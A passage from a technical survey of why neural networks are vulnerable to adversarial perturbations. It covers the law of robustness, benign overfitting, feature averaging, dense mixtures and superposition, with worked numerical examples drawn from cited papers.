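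Less noise also weakens the bound. Since ε cannot exceed σ², the factor ε/σ is at most σ. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) quotes a label error rate of 3.3% for widely used datasets. If 3.3% of two-class labels are wrong, σ² is 0.13, and the simple formula falls to 1 at about 19 million parameters instead of 150 million.

The bound is close to the best possible as a scaling law. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth fit that places a bump of height yᵢ, the label, around each training input xᵢ. It needs n(d + 1) parameters because it stores every training example in full. Squeezing the inputs into fewer dimensions first gives a smaller and steeper model, and varying the number of dimensions covers the rest of the trade-off between size and smoothness. The bump model outputs zero on new random inputs, which are far from all the stored ones, so it is useless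 as a classifier. Meeting the law's parameter count therefore does not by itself produce a useful margin on new data.

For real images, Bubeck and Sellke replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, because such images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. They call the exercise highly speculative. MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, but published estimates put its effective dimension slightly above 10. Assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they predict that a smooth fit needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is closer to these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example is, but the comparison is loose because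 the experiments measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks, while the theorem concerns training error and Euclidean slope.

ImageNet has about 14 million photographs, each with roughly 200,000 input values. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower than that and estimated that a smooth fit would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so the two suggested that robust models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small. This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks. They warn that such estimates may not suit the theorem, because data confined to a small region behave as if they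 had more dimensions.

### Other data and other measures of robustness

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved two lower bounds that hold for any data of bounded size, in any norm. The first, for models with p bounded parameters, is of order √(n/p). It no longer depends on d, and with n = 50,000 examples it falls to order 1 at p = 50,000. They infer that a moderately sized model may be enough for some data, but a weaker lower bound is not evidence that a small smooth model exists.

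Their second bound, of order n^(1/d), holds for models of any size. If a bounded space contains enough points, some must lie close together, and noise will give some of these neighbours different labels. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.004 in 3,000 dimensions and about 2 in 15 dimensions, so the bound matters only if the effective dimension is very low or the dataset is astronomically large.

Peter instead weakened the assumptions one at a time while keeping the √(nd/p) rate. The law still holds when the data have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided the model is not too large relative to the dataset. It also holds when successive examples depend on one another, as in a Markov chain.

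A bound on the Lipschitz constant applies to a function's steepest point, which may be far from any typical image. Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function is flat at almost every input, and we would have to measure how far the steep places are from an input to know whether an attacker can reach them.

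von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a law for a measure of this kind, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. It applies to classifiers whose output jumps from one label to another, for which a Lipschitz constant is meaningless. If such a classifier's training error is lower by ε than the best error rate that any classifier in its class achieves on the whole population, then

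average distance ≤ about (1/ε)√(p/(nd))

when p is at least n and d is large. With p = n, the distance is of order 1/√d, or 0.018 for 3,000 dimensions before the constants. A distance of order 1 again requires about nd parameters. The proof covers a finite set of classifiers satisfying mild regularity conditions, with p standing for the logarithm of their number. For continuously adjustable models, von Berg and colleagues proved a related law based on score margins, which requires the underlying scores to be Lipschitz. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 found that both measures of stability rose with network width. This agrees with the direction of the law but does not test the factor of nd.

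Another gap lies between the error on training data and the error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers the squared error under the worst perturbation of length ρ. If a model has Lipschitz constant L, this error is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)² on the training set, because the perturbation can move each output by no more than Lρ. On new data it is at least σ², since no model can predict fresh noise. If σ² = 1, the ordinary training error is 0.25, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.49 on the training set and at least 1 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise therefore looks more robust on its training set than it is. *Does Order Matter* uses this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order as Wu, Huang and Zhang's second bound. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so it gives no reason to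 expect that adding parameters would close the gap.

### In-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, extended the idea to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They analysed a one-layer model with linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which language models combine parts of their input. Its tasks are linear regressions. The adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ and does not alter individual inputs. With d input dimensions, N examples in the prompt and attention heads of dimension m, the worst-case error is at most the ordinary error plus

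C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + terms of order 1/N

If this holds, the shift that a model can tolerate grows as √m. But the factor √(d/m) is a scaling assumption, so the proof assumes the benefit of size. The lemma meant to support this assumption bounds the predictor's sensitivity by a quantity that does not contain m.

The fitted coefficients come from simulated regressions. For head dimensions m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Offsetting a shift of size ρ took about a·ρ² extra examples, where a fell from 1,195 at m = 16 to 675 at m = 256. In another fit, the smallest adequate head dimension was 6.4 + 58.8ρ².

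Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest fraction of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this fraction was 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With four examples, it was slightly higher for the 3-billion-parameter model (0.60) than for the 7-billion-parameter one (0.57). Models that scored below 70% on clean prompts had almost no tolerance, largely because the test defines tolerance by that threshold. The test is only loosely related to adversarial sensitivity, because flipped labels are plainly visible and mislead about the task itself.

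### From necessary to sufficient

The law of robustness is a lower bound on the number of parameters a smooth fit needs. With too few parameters, every fit is steep somewhere. A smooth fit may exist once the network has enough parameters, but training won't necessarily find it.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that the outcome depends on the model. They measured sensitivity as the gradient's length times the input's length, which removes the effect of the data's scale. Their first model, a random features model, is a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random initial weights. If there are enough dimensions relative to the number of examples n, the model's sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6), however many units it has. This bound doubles when the number of examples grows 64-fold.

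Their second model is a two-layer network in the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation for very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. With an even activation, which gives the same output for t and −t, sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), the lowest value the law allows, so the network becomes robust once p exceeds about nd. The random-features result requires an activation with a nonzero average slope, which excludes even functions. In experiments with random features on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bombari and colleagues found much higher sensitivity with tanh, an S-shaped activation, than with the even function t².

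### Harmless for test error, harmful under attack

A large model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict new examples almost as well as possible, which is known as benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that benign overfitting can leave a model extremely sensitive to adversarial perturbations even when the true relationship is not.

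Their main case is linear regression with far more weights than examples. Of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly, training picks the shortest. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others, which form the tail. Let T be the total variance in the tail. The tail part of each input then has a squared length of about T, and the tail parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular. To absorb the noise zᵢ in label i, the model can add zᵢ/T times that example's tail part to its weights. This corrects the output for example i and hardly affects the others. Over n examples:

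squared length added to the weights ≈ nσ²/T

error added on new inputs ≈ nσ²/R

Here R is the effective number of tail directions, which equals their actual number if all have the same variance. Suppose n = 1,000, σ² = 1, T = 1 and R = 100,000. The noise adds only 0.01 to the test error, but it gives the weight vector a length of about 32. A perturbation of length 0.1 can move the output by 3.2, more than three times the standard deviation of the label noise. Noise stored in the weights made Ranade and Sahai's averaging predictor fragile in the same way.

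Hao and Zhang proved that as n grows, the test error tends to the best possible while the adversarial error under any fixed L2 budget tends to infinity. The result requires the number of strong directions to be small compared with n, R to be large compared with n, and the noise σ² to be much larger than T/n. Without noise, the adversarial error does not blow up, because the learned weights are then a projection of the true weights and cannot be longer than them.

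The linear result is consistent with the law of robustness. A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so p = d and the law's bound, √(nd/p), equals √n however large the model is. For 1,000 examples the bound is about 32, which is also the length of the weight vector in the example. The model has many parameters relative to its number of examples but only one per dimension, and the law requires about n per dimension for a smooth fit.

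This explanation does not cover Hao and Zhang's second case. They proved a similar result for wide two-layer networks in the tangent-kernel regime, with inputs that again have a long tail of weak directions. Under their conditions, the number of units is much larger than d² and the number of examples, n, is much smaller than d, so the network has more than d³ parameters while nd is less than d². The network easily meets the law's condition on size, but gradient descent still ends at a highly sensitive fit. The result does not contradict Bombari and colleagues' robust case, because this network uses the activation max(0, t), which is not an even function.

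Penalising long weight vectors, as ridge regression does, reduces sensitivity but can make the test error fall more slowly. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, no strength of penalty both keeps the error under attack bounded and lets the test error fall as fast as it does without a penalty. The test error may still become small with a penalty that keeps the error under attack bounded. The conditions include that the input variances and the true weights fall off slowly from one direction to the next. If either falls off quickly, a model restricted to the leading directions can be both accurate and robust.

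The theorem also does not apply if training stops before the error drops below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke mention this option and cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Early stopping addresses only the sensitivity that comes from fitting noise, however, and gradient descent can be biased toward fragile solutions for other reasons, which depend on how it combines the features in the training data.

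## The view that pooling many features makes a network fragile

A network can be fragile because it relies on many features at once, even if it has fitted no noise and each feature carries real information about the class. An attacker who moves all the features slightly can change the network's decision. In some models of the data, a network can be very accurate only by pooling weak features. In others, a robust network exists, but gradient descent finds one that pools features instead.

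### One strong clue and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues analysed a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

The average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the mean lies three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label with 51% accuracy.

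An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η (0.06 here) can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves each one's mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite class, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, since reversing its sign takes a change of more than 1.

A classifier could ignore the weak features, but its accuracy would then be only p. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a classifier gets a share e of clean examples wrong, then under an L-infinity budget of at least 2η

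robust accuracy ≤ ep/(1 − p)

Suppose p = 0.95 and the classifier is 99% accurate. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those wrong. So when the strong and weak features conflict, its prediction must follow the weak features at least four times in five. The attacker can create the same conflict in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then be correct on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all examples. This limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76% if clean accuracy is 96%, and to 95% if clean accuracy is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both.

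More data or more units would not help, because the limit applies to every classifier. The limit holds only when p is below 1. If some robust feature always predicted the class correctly, a classifier could be both accurate and robust, but nobody knows whether real image classes have such a feature.

Whether pooling makes a network fragile also depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L2 budget, moving the average of the weak features to zero takes a perturbation of length η√d = 3, while moving the strong feature to zero takes a perturbation of length 1. Against an attack of length 1, the pooled classifier keeps an accuracy of 97.7%, while a classifier that uses only the strong feature can fail on every example. Here, as in the averaging example with weaker copies of the signal, pooling is harmful only under the L-infinity budget.

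Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained on this distribution has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Training against attacks instead gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked examples, for any budget below 1. Similarly, in linear classifiers for handwritten digits, they found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, and that adding more such pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

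### Useful but fragile features in photographs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) made a corresponding claim about image networks. According to the summary in *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), these networks learn robust features along with patterns that predict the class well but are easy to disturb and often make no sense to people.

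The main evidence is a relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. Nearly all the resulting images look mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on them classified ordinary test images much better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with the new classes.

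Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that useful features explain only some adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. Adversarial examples can therefore also come from errors in a network that reflect nothing in the data. The relabelling experiment also leaves open whether the features are fragile because the network pools many of them.

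### Feature averaging

Li and colleagues studied data for which an accurate and robust classifier exists. The examples form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ all have length √d and are orthogonal to one another, and each example is a centre plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. About half of the clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative. During training the network is given the class of each example but not its cluster.

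The network has two layers, and its hidden units compute max(0, w·x + b), the common activation known as ReLU. Half of the units add to the score and half subtract from it. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent makes the weights of every positive unit converge to a multiple of the average of the positive centres, and those of every negative unit to a multiple of the average of the negative centres. They call this feature averaging. Up to scale, the network computes

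score = max(0, P·x) − max(0, N·x)

where P is the sum of the positive centres and N is the sum of the negative ones.

On a clean example from a positive cluster, P·x is about d, because the example's own centre contributes d and the others contribute nothing. N·x is about zero. The attacker subtracts t(P − N) from the input. With k/2 clusters in each class, P·x falls by tkd/2 and N·x rises by the same amount, so the score reaches zero at t = 1/k. The vector P − N has length √(kd), which gives:

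distance to the boundary ≈ √(kd)/k = √(d/k)

For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the averaging network's distance is 10. Two centres are √(2d) = 44.7 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be 22.4 from each. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that no classifier can withstand attacks of that length on all clusters, and that choosing the nearest centre comes close to this limit when the dimension is large. The gap widens as the number of clusters grows. With k = 100, the averaging network's distance falls to 3.2, while half the distance between centres stays at 22.4.

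A network with one unit per cluster avoids the problem. Unit j computes max(0, μⱼ·x − d/2), which is positive on its own cluster and zero on the others. Only one unit is active near any example, so the slope of the score is √d instead of √(kd), and changing the answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

Unlike the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model, these features occur one at a time, with each example containing only one of the k. The averaging network's score still responds to all of them. The other k − 1 features add nothing to the margin on that example but give the attacker more directions to use, so pooling is harmful here even under an L2 budget.

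### How training arrives at the average

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this outcome and explained it by what happens early in training. If the initial weights are very small, the units change direction before they grow. During this first phase, each positive unit turns towards the sum of the positive examples that activate it minus the sum of the negative ones that do. A ReLU unit gives every active example the same weight, however well the example matches the unit's current direction, so the positive centres pull the unit equally and it ends up pointing at their average.

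In their proof, Li and colleagues show that after the first update, every positive example activates every positive unit. They also show that the examples' margins stay nearly equal during training, so no cluster contributes much more to the updates than another.

Min and Vidal tested the explanation by changing the activation. Their alternative, pReLU, multiplies a ReLU unit's output by a power of the cosine between the unit's weights and the input. When their parameter p is 3, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the square of its cosine. A cluster centre with a cosine of 0.6 then pulls four times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.3, so the unit tends to turn towards the nearest centre. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The dominant ReLU units each aligned with one of the two class averages, whereas the pReLU units together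 learned all ten centres. The pReLU network was also much more robust to L2 attacks.

### Why adding units does not help

A network with 2,000 units for ten clusters has far more units than it needs, but the redundancy doesn't help because the positive units all have the same direction. Averaging over more of them leaves the slope unchanged.

Li and colleagues proved their theorem only for networks whose width is proportional to k. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result, which holds for two-layer ReLU networks of any width and does not require small initial weights. It assumes only that training, idealised as infinitely small steps, at some point brings the average loss below 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Earlier work had shown that the direction of the weights then converges to a stationary point of the problem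 of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every network satisfying the conditions for such a point classifies new examples well but is fragile. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's answer on almost all new examples. The perturbation always lies along P − N, so an attacker can use the same one, up to its sign, on every example and every such network.

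The theorem allows centres that are only nearly at right angles. If the centres point in random directions, there can be about √d clusters, ignoring logarithms, and the perturbation is then of order d^(1/4). With 10,000 dimensions, the perturbation is 10 before constants, while √d is 100.

Robust networks exist at every width of k or more. Frei and colleagues constructed an accurate one whose answer changes only under a perturbation longer than √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even memorising the training examples and copying the nearest one's label withstands perturbations of order √d. The trained network is less robust than this memorisation, however many units it has.

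The cluster data have no label noise, and k units are enough for a robust fit, so the network has enough capacity to be robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) had proved the same bias in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, but only for robustness on the training examples. Their theorem required those examples to be nearly at right angles to one another, so there had to be fewer examples than input dimensions. Frei and colleagues' result covers new examples and much larger training sets.

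### Training with finer labels

If averaging results from merging clusters under one label, separate labels should prevent it. Li and colleagues trained a similar network to name the cluster of each example, then added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get the two-class answer. They proved that each unit in this network aligns with one cluster centre and that the two-class answer withstands perturbations of order √d. The guaranteed distance is √d/10, which exceeds √(d/k) only for more than 100 clusters, so the theorem shows how robustness scales but gives little information about a case with ten.

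Finer labels do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues also constructed a network in which each unit's weights are the centre of its own cluster plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network identifies the clusters almost perfectly, but perturbations of order √(d/k) still change its two-class answer. Gradient descent happens not to reach this solution.

Their experiments compared training with two labels and training with ten:

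- **Synthetic clusters.** They used 1,000 examples from ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions and a network with ten hidden units. By the formulas above, the averaging network's distance is 17.5 and the half-distance between centres is 39.2.
- **MNIST.** They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch to tell even digits from odd ones, with either the two parity labels or the ten digit labels.
- **CIFAR-10.** They trained the same kind of network to separate the first five classes from the other five.

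In all three cases, the ten-label models had higher robust accuracy under L2 attacks as the attack budget grew. On the two image datasets, they also had higher robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks. The weights of the synthetic networks matched the theory: they were averages of the centres when there were two labels and separate centres when there were ten.

Li and colleagues looked for the same pattern on CIFAR-10 by retraining the last two layers of a ResNet-18. With two labels, each group's weights correlated about equally with all five classes that shared a label. With ten labels, each group's weights correlated mainly with one class. But the earlier layers had already been trained on CIFAR-10, so their outputs formed separate clusters, as the theory assumes. The results from networks trained from scratch show that finer labels help, but not that the two-label networks were fragile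 because they averaged features.

Another experiment on the synthetic data applied adversarial training to a network with 100 hidden units and only two labels. Attacks of length 40, very close to the half-distance of 39.2, gave the best robustness. The hidden units partly separated the clusters, and the network became much more robust, though slightly less so than with ten labels. Adversarial training thus changed the weights in the same direction as knowledge of the clusters did.

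### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed a milder form of pooling, in which units learn mostly the right features. Each input in their model combines a few of d orthogonal features, and the label depends on a weighted sum of all the features. They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network leaves a small amount of almost every feature in each unit's weights, which they call a dense mixture. This mixture builds up because each gradient step adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average.

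Suppose there are 10,000 features and a unit has a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.003 on each of the others. The small weights form a vector of length 0.3. A clean input of length 1 with ten active features typically shifts the unit by only 0.003 through these small weights. A perturbation of length 0.5 along their vector shifts it by 0.15, 50 times as much. Because many units share these small weights, an attacker can shift them all at once, whereas an attack on a single feature would mainly affect the units that detect it.

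Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network has almost perfect clean accuracy and almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each weight vector intact, which is why they call it feature purification. In their setting, it makes the network robust to every perturbation of the given size, even if training uses a simple one-step attack. Linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's tangent-kernel approximation can't achieve this however they are trained, because they can't filter out small signals while responding to large ones. Robustness therefore requires a certain complexity, as in the smooth-fit view, but ordinary training does not use it.

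They also studied deeper networks, comparing the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell from more than 80% to more than 65%, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. Most units' weights remained highly correlated with their values before adversarial training, whereas trained weights had little correlation with their random starting values. This fits purification, but some similarity was to be expected because adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights. The comparison also does not establish that changes to the mixtures caused the gain in robustness.

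### How far the results extend

The clean pattern of averages broke down in Li and colleagues' synthetic experiments when they increased either the initial weights or the size of the training steps. Networks that escape averaging may still be fragile, since Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to any starting point from which training reaches a low loss. That theorem describes a limit, though, and training can approach it very slowly. Li and colleagues' theorem covers a finite number of steps but requires the input dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Taken literally, ten clusters would need 10 billion dimensions. In experiments, however, Li and colleagues and Min and Vidal found averaging in networks with at most a few thousand input dimensions.

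More data does not remove it either. Li and colleagues found the same averages with 50,000 synthetic examples as with 1,000. They also found them with noisier clusters and with centres of unequal length.

No theorem here covers deep networks. Min and Vidal (2025) trained several models on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network with 200 units was fragile, and neither using four layers nor switching to tanh activation fixed this. A two-layer pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness without adversarial training. They proved that pReLU networks reach near-optimal robustness for any p above 2 when the clusters are tight and the initial weights are small. The proof also requires each unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random initial weights do not satisfy this condition in high dimensions, although training from them worked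 in the experiments.

pReLU also helps somewhat beyond the idealised data. Min and Vidal (2024) trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and those with larger p were more robust to L-infinity attacks and no less accurate. However, the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the cluster explanation does not fully account for the gain. Their activations did spread over more dimensions than those in the ReLU network.

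Feature averaging across classes cannot be the only reason image networks are fragile. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench learned from all ten labels and still had no robust accuracy. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also merge many local features within a class, such as the parts of an object. They cite studies in which labels for object parts made recognition more robust. If they are right, the relevant clusters are much finer than the classes, and the experiments with ten labels removed only part of the averaging.

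The assumption of right angles is the hardest to relate to real networks. Li and colleagues varied the cosine between centres only up to 0.009, which is less than the typical 0.018 between random directions in 3,072 dimensions. Larger overlaps might make averaging more likely. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression task in which a network must recover k hidden directions. It proves that averaging the directions is an unstable solution when their overlap is small, but becomes a stable minimum above a threshold that falls as k grows. It does not measure robustness. In the theorems of Li and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and Li, the features do not overlap at all, so the fragility comes entirely from how the network combines them.

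## The view that packing features into too few dimensions makes a network fragile

On this view, superposition is itself a weakness, because an attacker can change one feature's activation by perturbing all the others that overlap with it. A wider layer has room to separate its features, but the extra room makes it more robust only if training separates them.

### How interference becomes an attack

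Suppose a layer stores feature i by adding aᵢfᵢ to its activations, where aᵢ is the feature's strength and fᵢ is a direction of length 1. The next layer reads feature t by projecting the activations onto fₜ:

reading of t = aₜ + sum over the other features of aᵢ(fₜ·fᵢ)

The sum is the interference, and it tends to be small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once and their overlaps with fₜ have mixed signs. The network can also subtract a constant from the reading before a ReLU, so that small false activations become zero.

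Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, half positively and half negatively. If five of them are active at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.1 × √5 = 0.22, and subtracting 0.3 usually removes it. An attacker can change all 100 by 0.1, raising those with positive overlap and lowering those with negative overlap. Each change adds 0.01 to the reading, but together they add 1, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.7.

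How much the overlap helps an attacker depends on which norm limits the perturbation. If each input coordinate controls one feature, the reading has a weight of 1 on its own input and ±0.1 on 100 others. These weights have an L2 norm of √(1 + 100 × 0.01) = 1.41 and an L1 norm of 11, whereas both norms would be 1 without overlap. The overlap therefore makes the reading 41% more sensitive under an L2 budget and 11 times as sensitive under an L-infinity budget.

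The L2 result has a simple general form. When n features are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all n (itself included) add up to n/m. Ignoring the ReLU:

largest change in a reading under an L2 budget = ε√(n/m)

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Suppose two dimensions represent three classes with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71), and an input contains evidence of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 for them. The activations are (0.6, 0.5), so class 1 leads class 2 by 0.1. Raising only the evidence for class 3 by 0.1 moves the activations to (0.53, 0.57), which changes the answer to class 2 even though class 1 still has the most evidence. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), evidence for class 3 would raise the scores of classes 1 and 2 equally and could not change which of those two leads. Stevinson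 and colleagues use a similar pair of arrangements to show that two networks with equally crowded layers can be vulnerable to different attacks.

### The first toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data, so they knew what the features were. Each input is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and tries to restore it:

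h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. When the features were dense, the network represented m of them at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, first in opposite pairs that share a dimension and then in tighter arrangements such as pentagons. Representing an extra feature lowers the error whenever that feature occurs, and interference adds less error when few features occur together.

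Elhage and colleagues measured crowding by the number of features per dimension, calculated as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, m. The sum approximates the number of represented features because each has a direction of length about 1, while ignored features have directions of length about 0. They then attacked the networks under an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Gradient attacks worked poorly on very sparse data because the ReLU units were at zero 99% of the time, so they derived the best attack on each feature by hand and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Unlimited data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, since the best fit to sparse data still uses superposition.

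One objection is that the measure "features per dimension" depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by ten raises the measure a hundredfold without changing any of the classifier's answers. The toy model avoids this problem because it uses the same weights to store and read the features and has to restore them at their original size, which fixes the scale. Elhage and colleagues also defined a measure for individual features that does not depend on scale, and it broadly agrees with the cruder one. The objection still applies to ordinary networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also raises it and develops a different measure for networks whose true features are unknown.

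The other objection is that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to use, so the number of features, rather than their overlap, could make the network fragile. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, not just the network. Answering this objection requires experiments that vary crowding without changing sparsity.

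### Training against attacks and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different sparsities, with each feature's chance of being active ranging from 100% down to 10%. Their main attack adds a little noise to avoid the problem of inactive ReLU units, then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition. They argue that sparser inputs on their own should have reduced vulnerability, since they leave fewer ReLU units open to attack.

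In one clear exception to the rise, vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, although the layer was more crowded than before. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but the ReLU probably contributed to it. If two features point in exactly opposite directions and there is no bias, one reading is the negative of the other, so at most one of the two outputs can be above zero. Elhage and colleagues had shown that such negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. Denser arrangements also have positive overlaps, which can push several outputs above zero at once.

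Gorton and Lewis then trained a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same data sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable, so a change in sparsity cannot explain the difference. In a comparison of one robust and one non-robust network, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust one. But adversarial training reduced both the number of represented features and their overlap, so this experiment doesn't separate their effects either. Many of the robust networks were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Superposition is hard to remove with adversarial training. In a brief trial by Elhage and colleagues, it disappeared completely only when the training attacks were 80% as long as the inputs.

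Gorton and Lewis used the accuracy of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for feature packing in real networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few entries at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained the autoencoders on ResNet-18 image networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the number of active entries fixed at 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

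Gorton and Lewis read the lower error as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with more features in the same space is harder to rebuild from a few entries. The error can also fall for at least one other reason, though they could think of none. A layer with 32 features at right angles, all active on every input, has no superposition, yet an autoencoder limited to eight entries will rebuild it badly. If training against attacks left only eight of those features active, the error would fall to almost zero without any change in overlap. The proxy can therefore show that robust networks have activations that are easier to describe with a few directions, but not that those directions overlap less. Nor can it show that overlap made the ordinary networks fragile, since nobody intervened on superposition in these networks.

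In the last stage of ResNet-18, an ordinary image activated an average of 126 entries in the autoencoder's dictionary, and an image altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. The one-step attack raised the number only to 128. Strong attacks would cause a large increase if they add up many small activations. The increase could also arise because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images and needs many entries to describe unfamiliar activations.

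Bereska and colleagues found that training against attacks does not always reduce the number of features. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they counted effective features from each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation:

effective features = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ)

A hundred entries with equal shares count as 100, and the count approaches 1 if a single entry dominates. A layer is in superposition when the count exceeds its number of units. Adversarial training raised the count by up to 100% on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks lost features even on easy tasks. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

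This may reconcile the results of Bereska and colleagues with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which makes it a hard task for a ResNet-18, so Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction there. Their counts have weaknesses, since they depend on the size of the dictionary and on how the autoencoder was trained, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using them only for comparisons. Even so, a network can evidently become more robust while its number of effective features rises.

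### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

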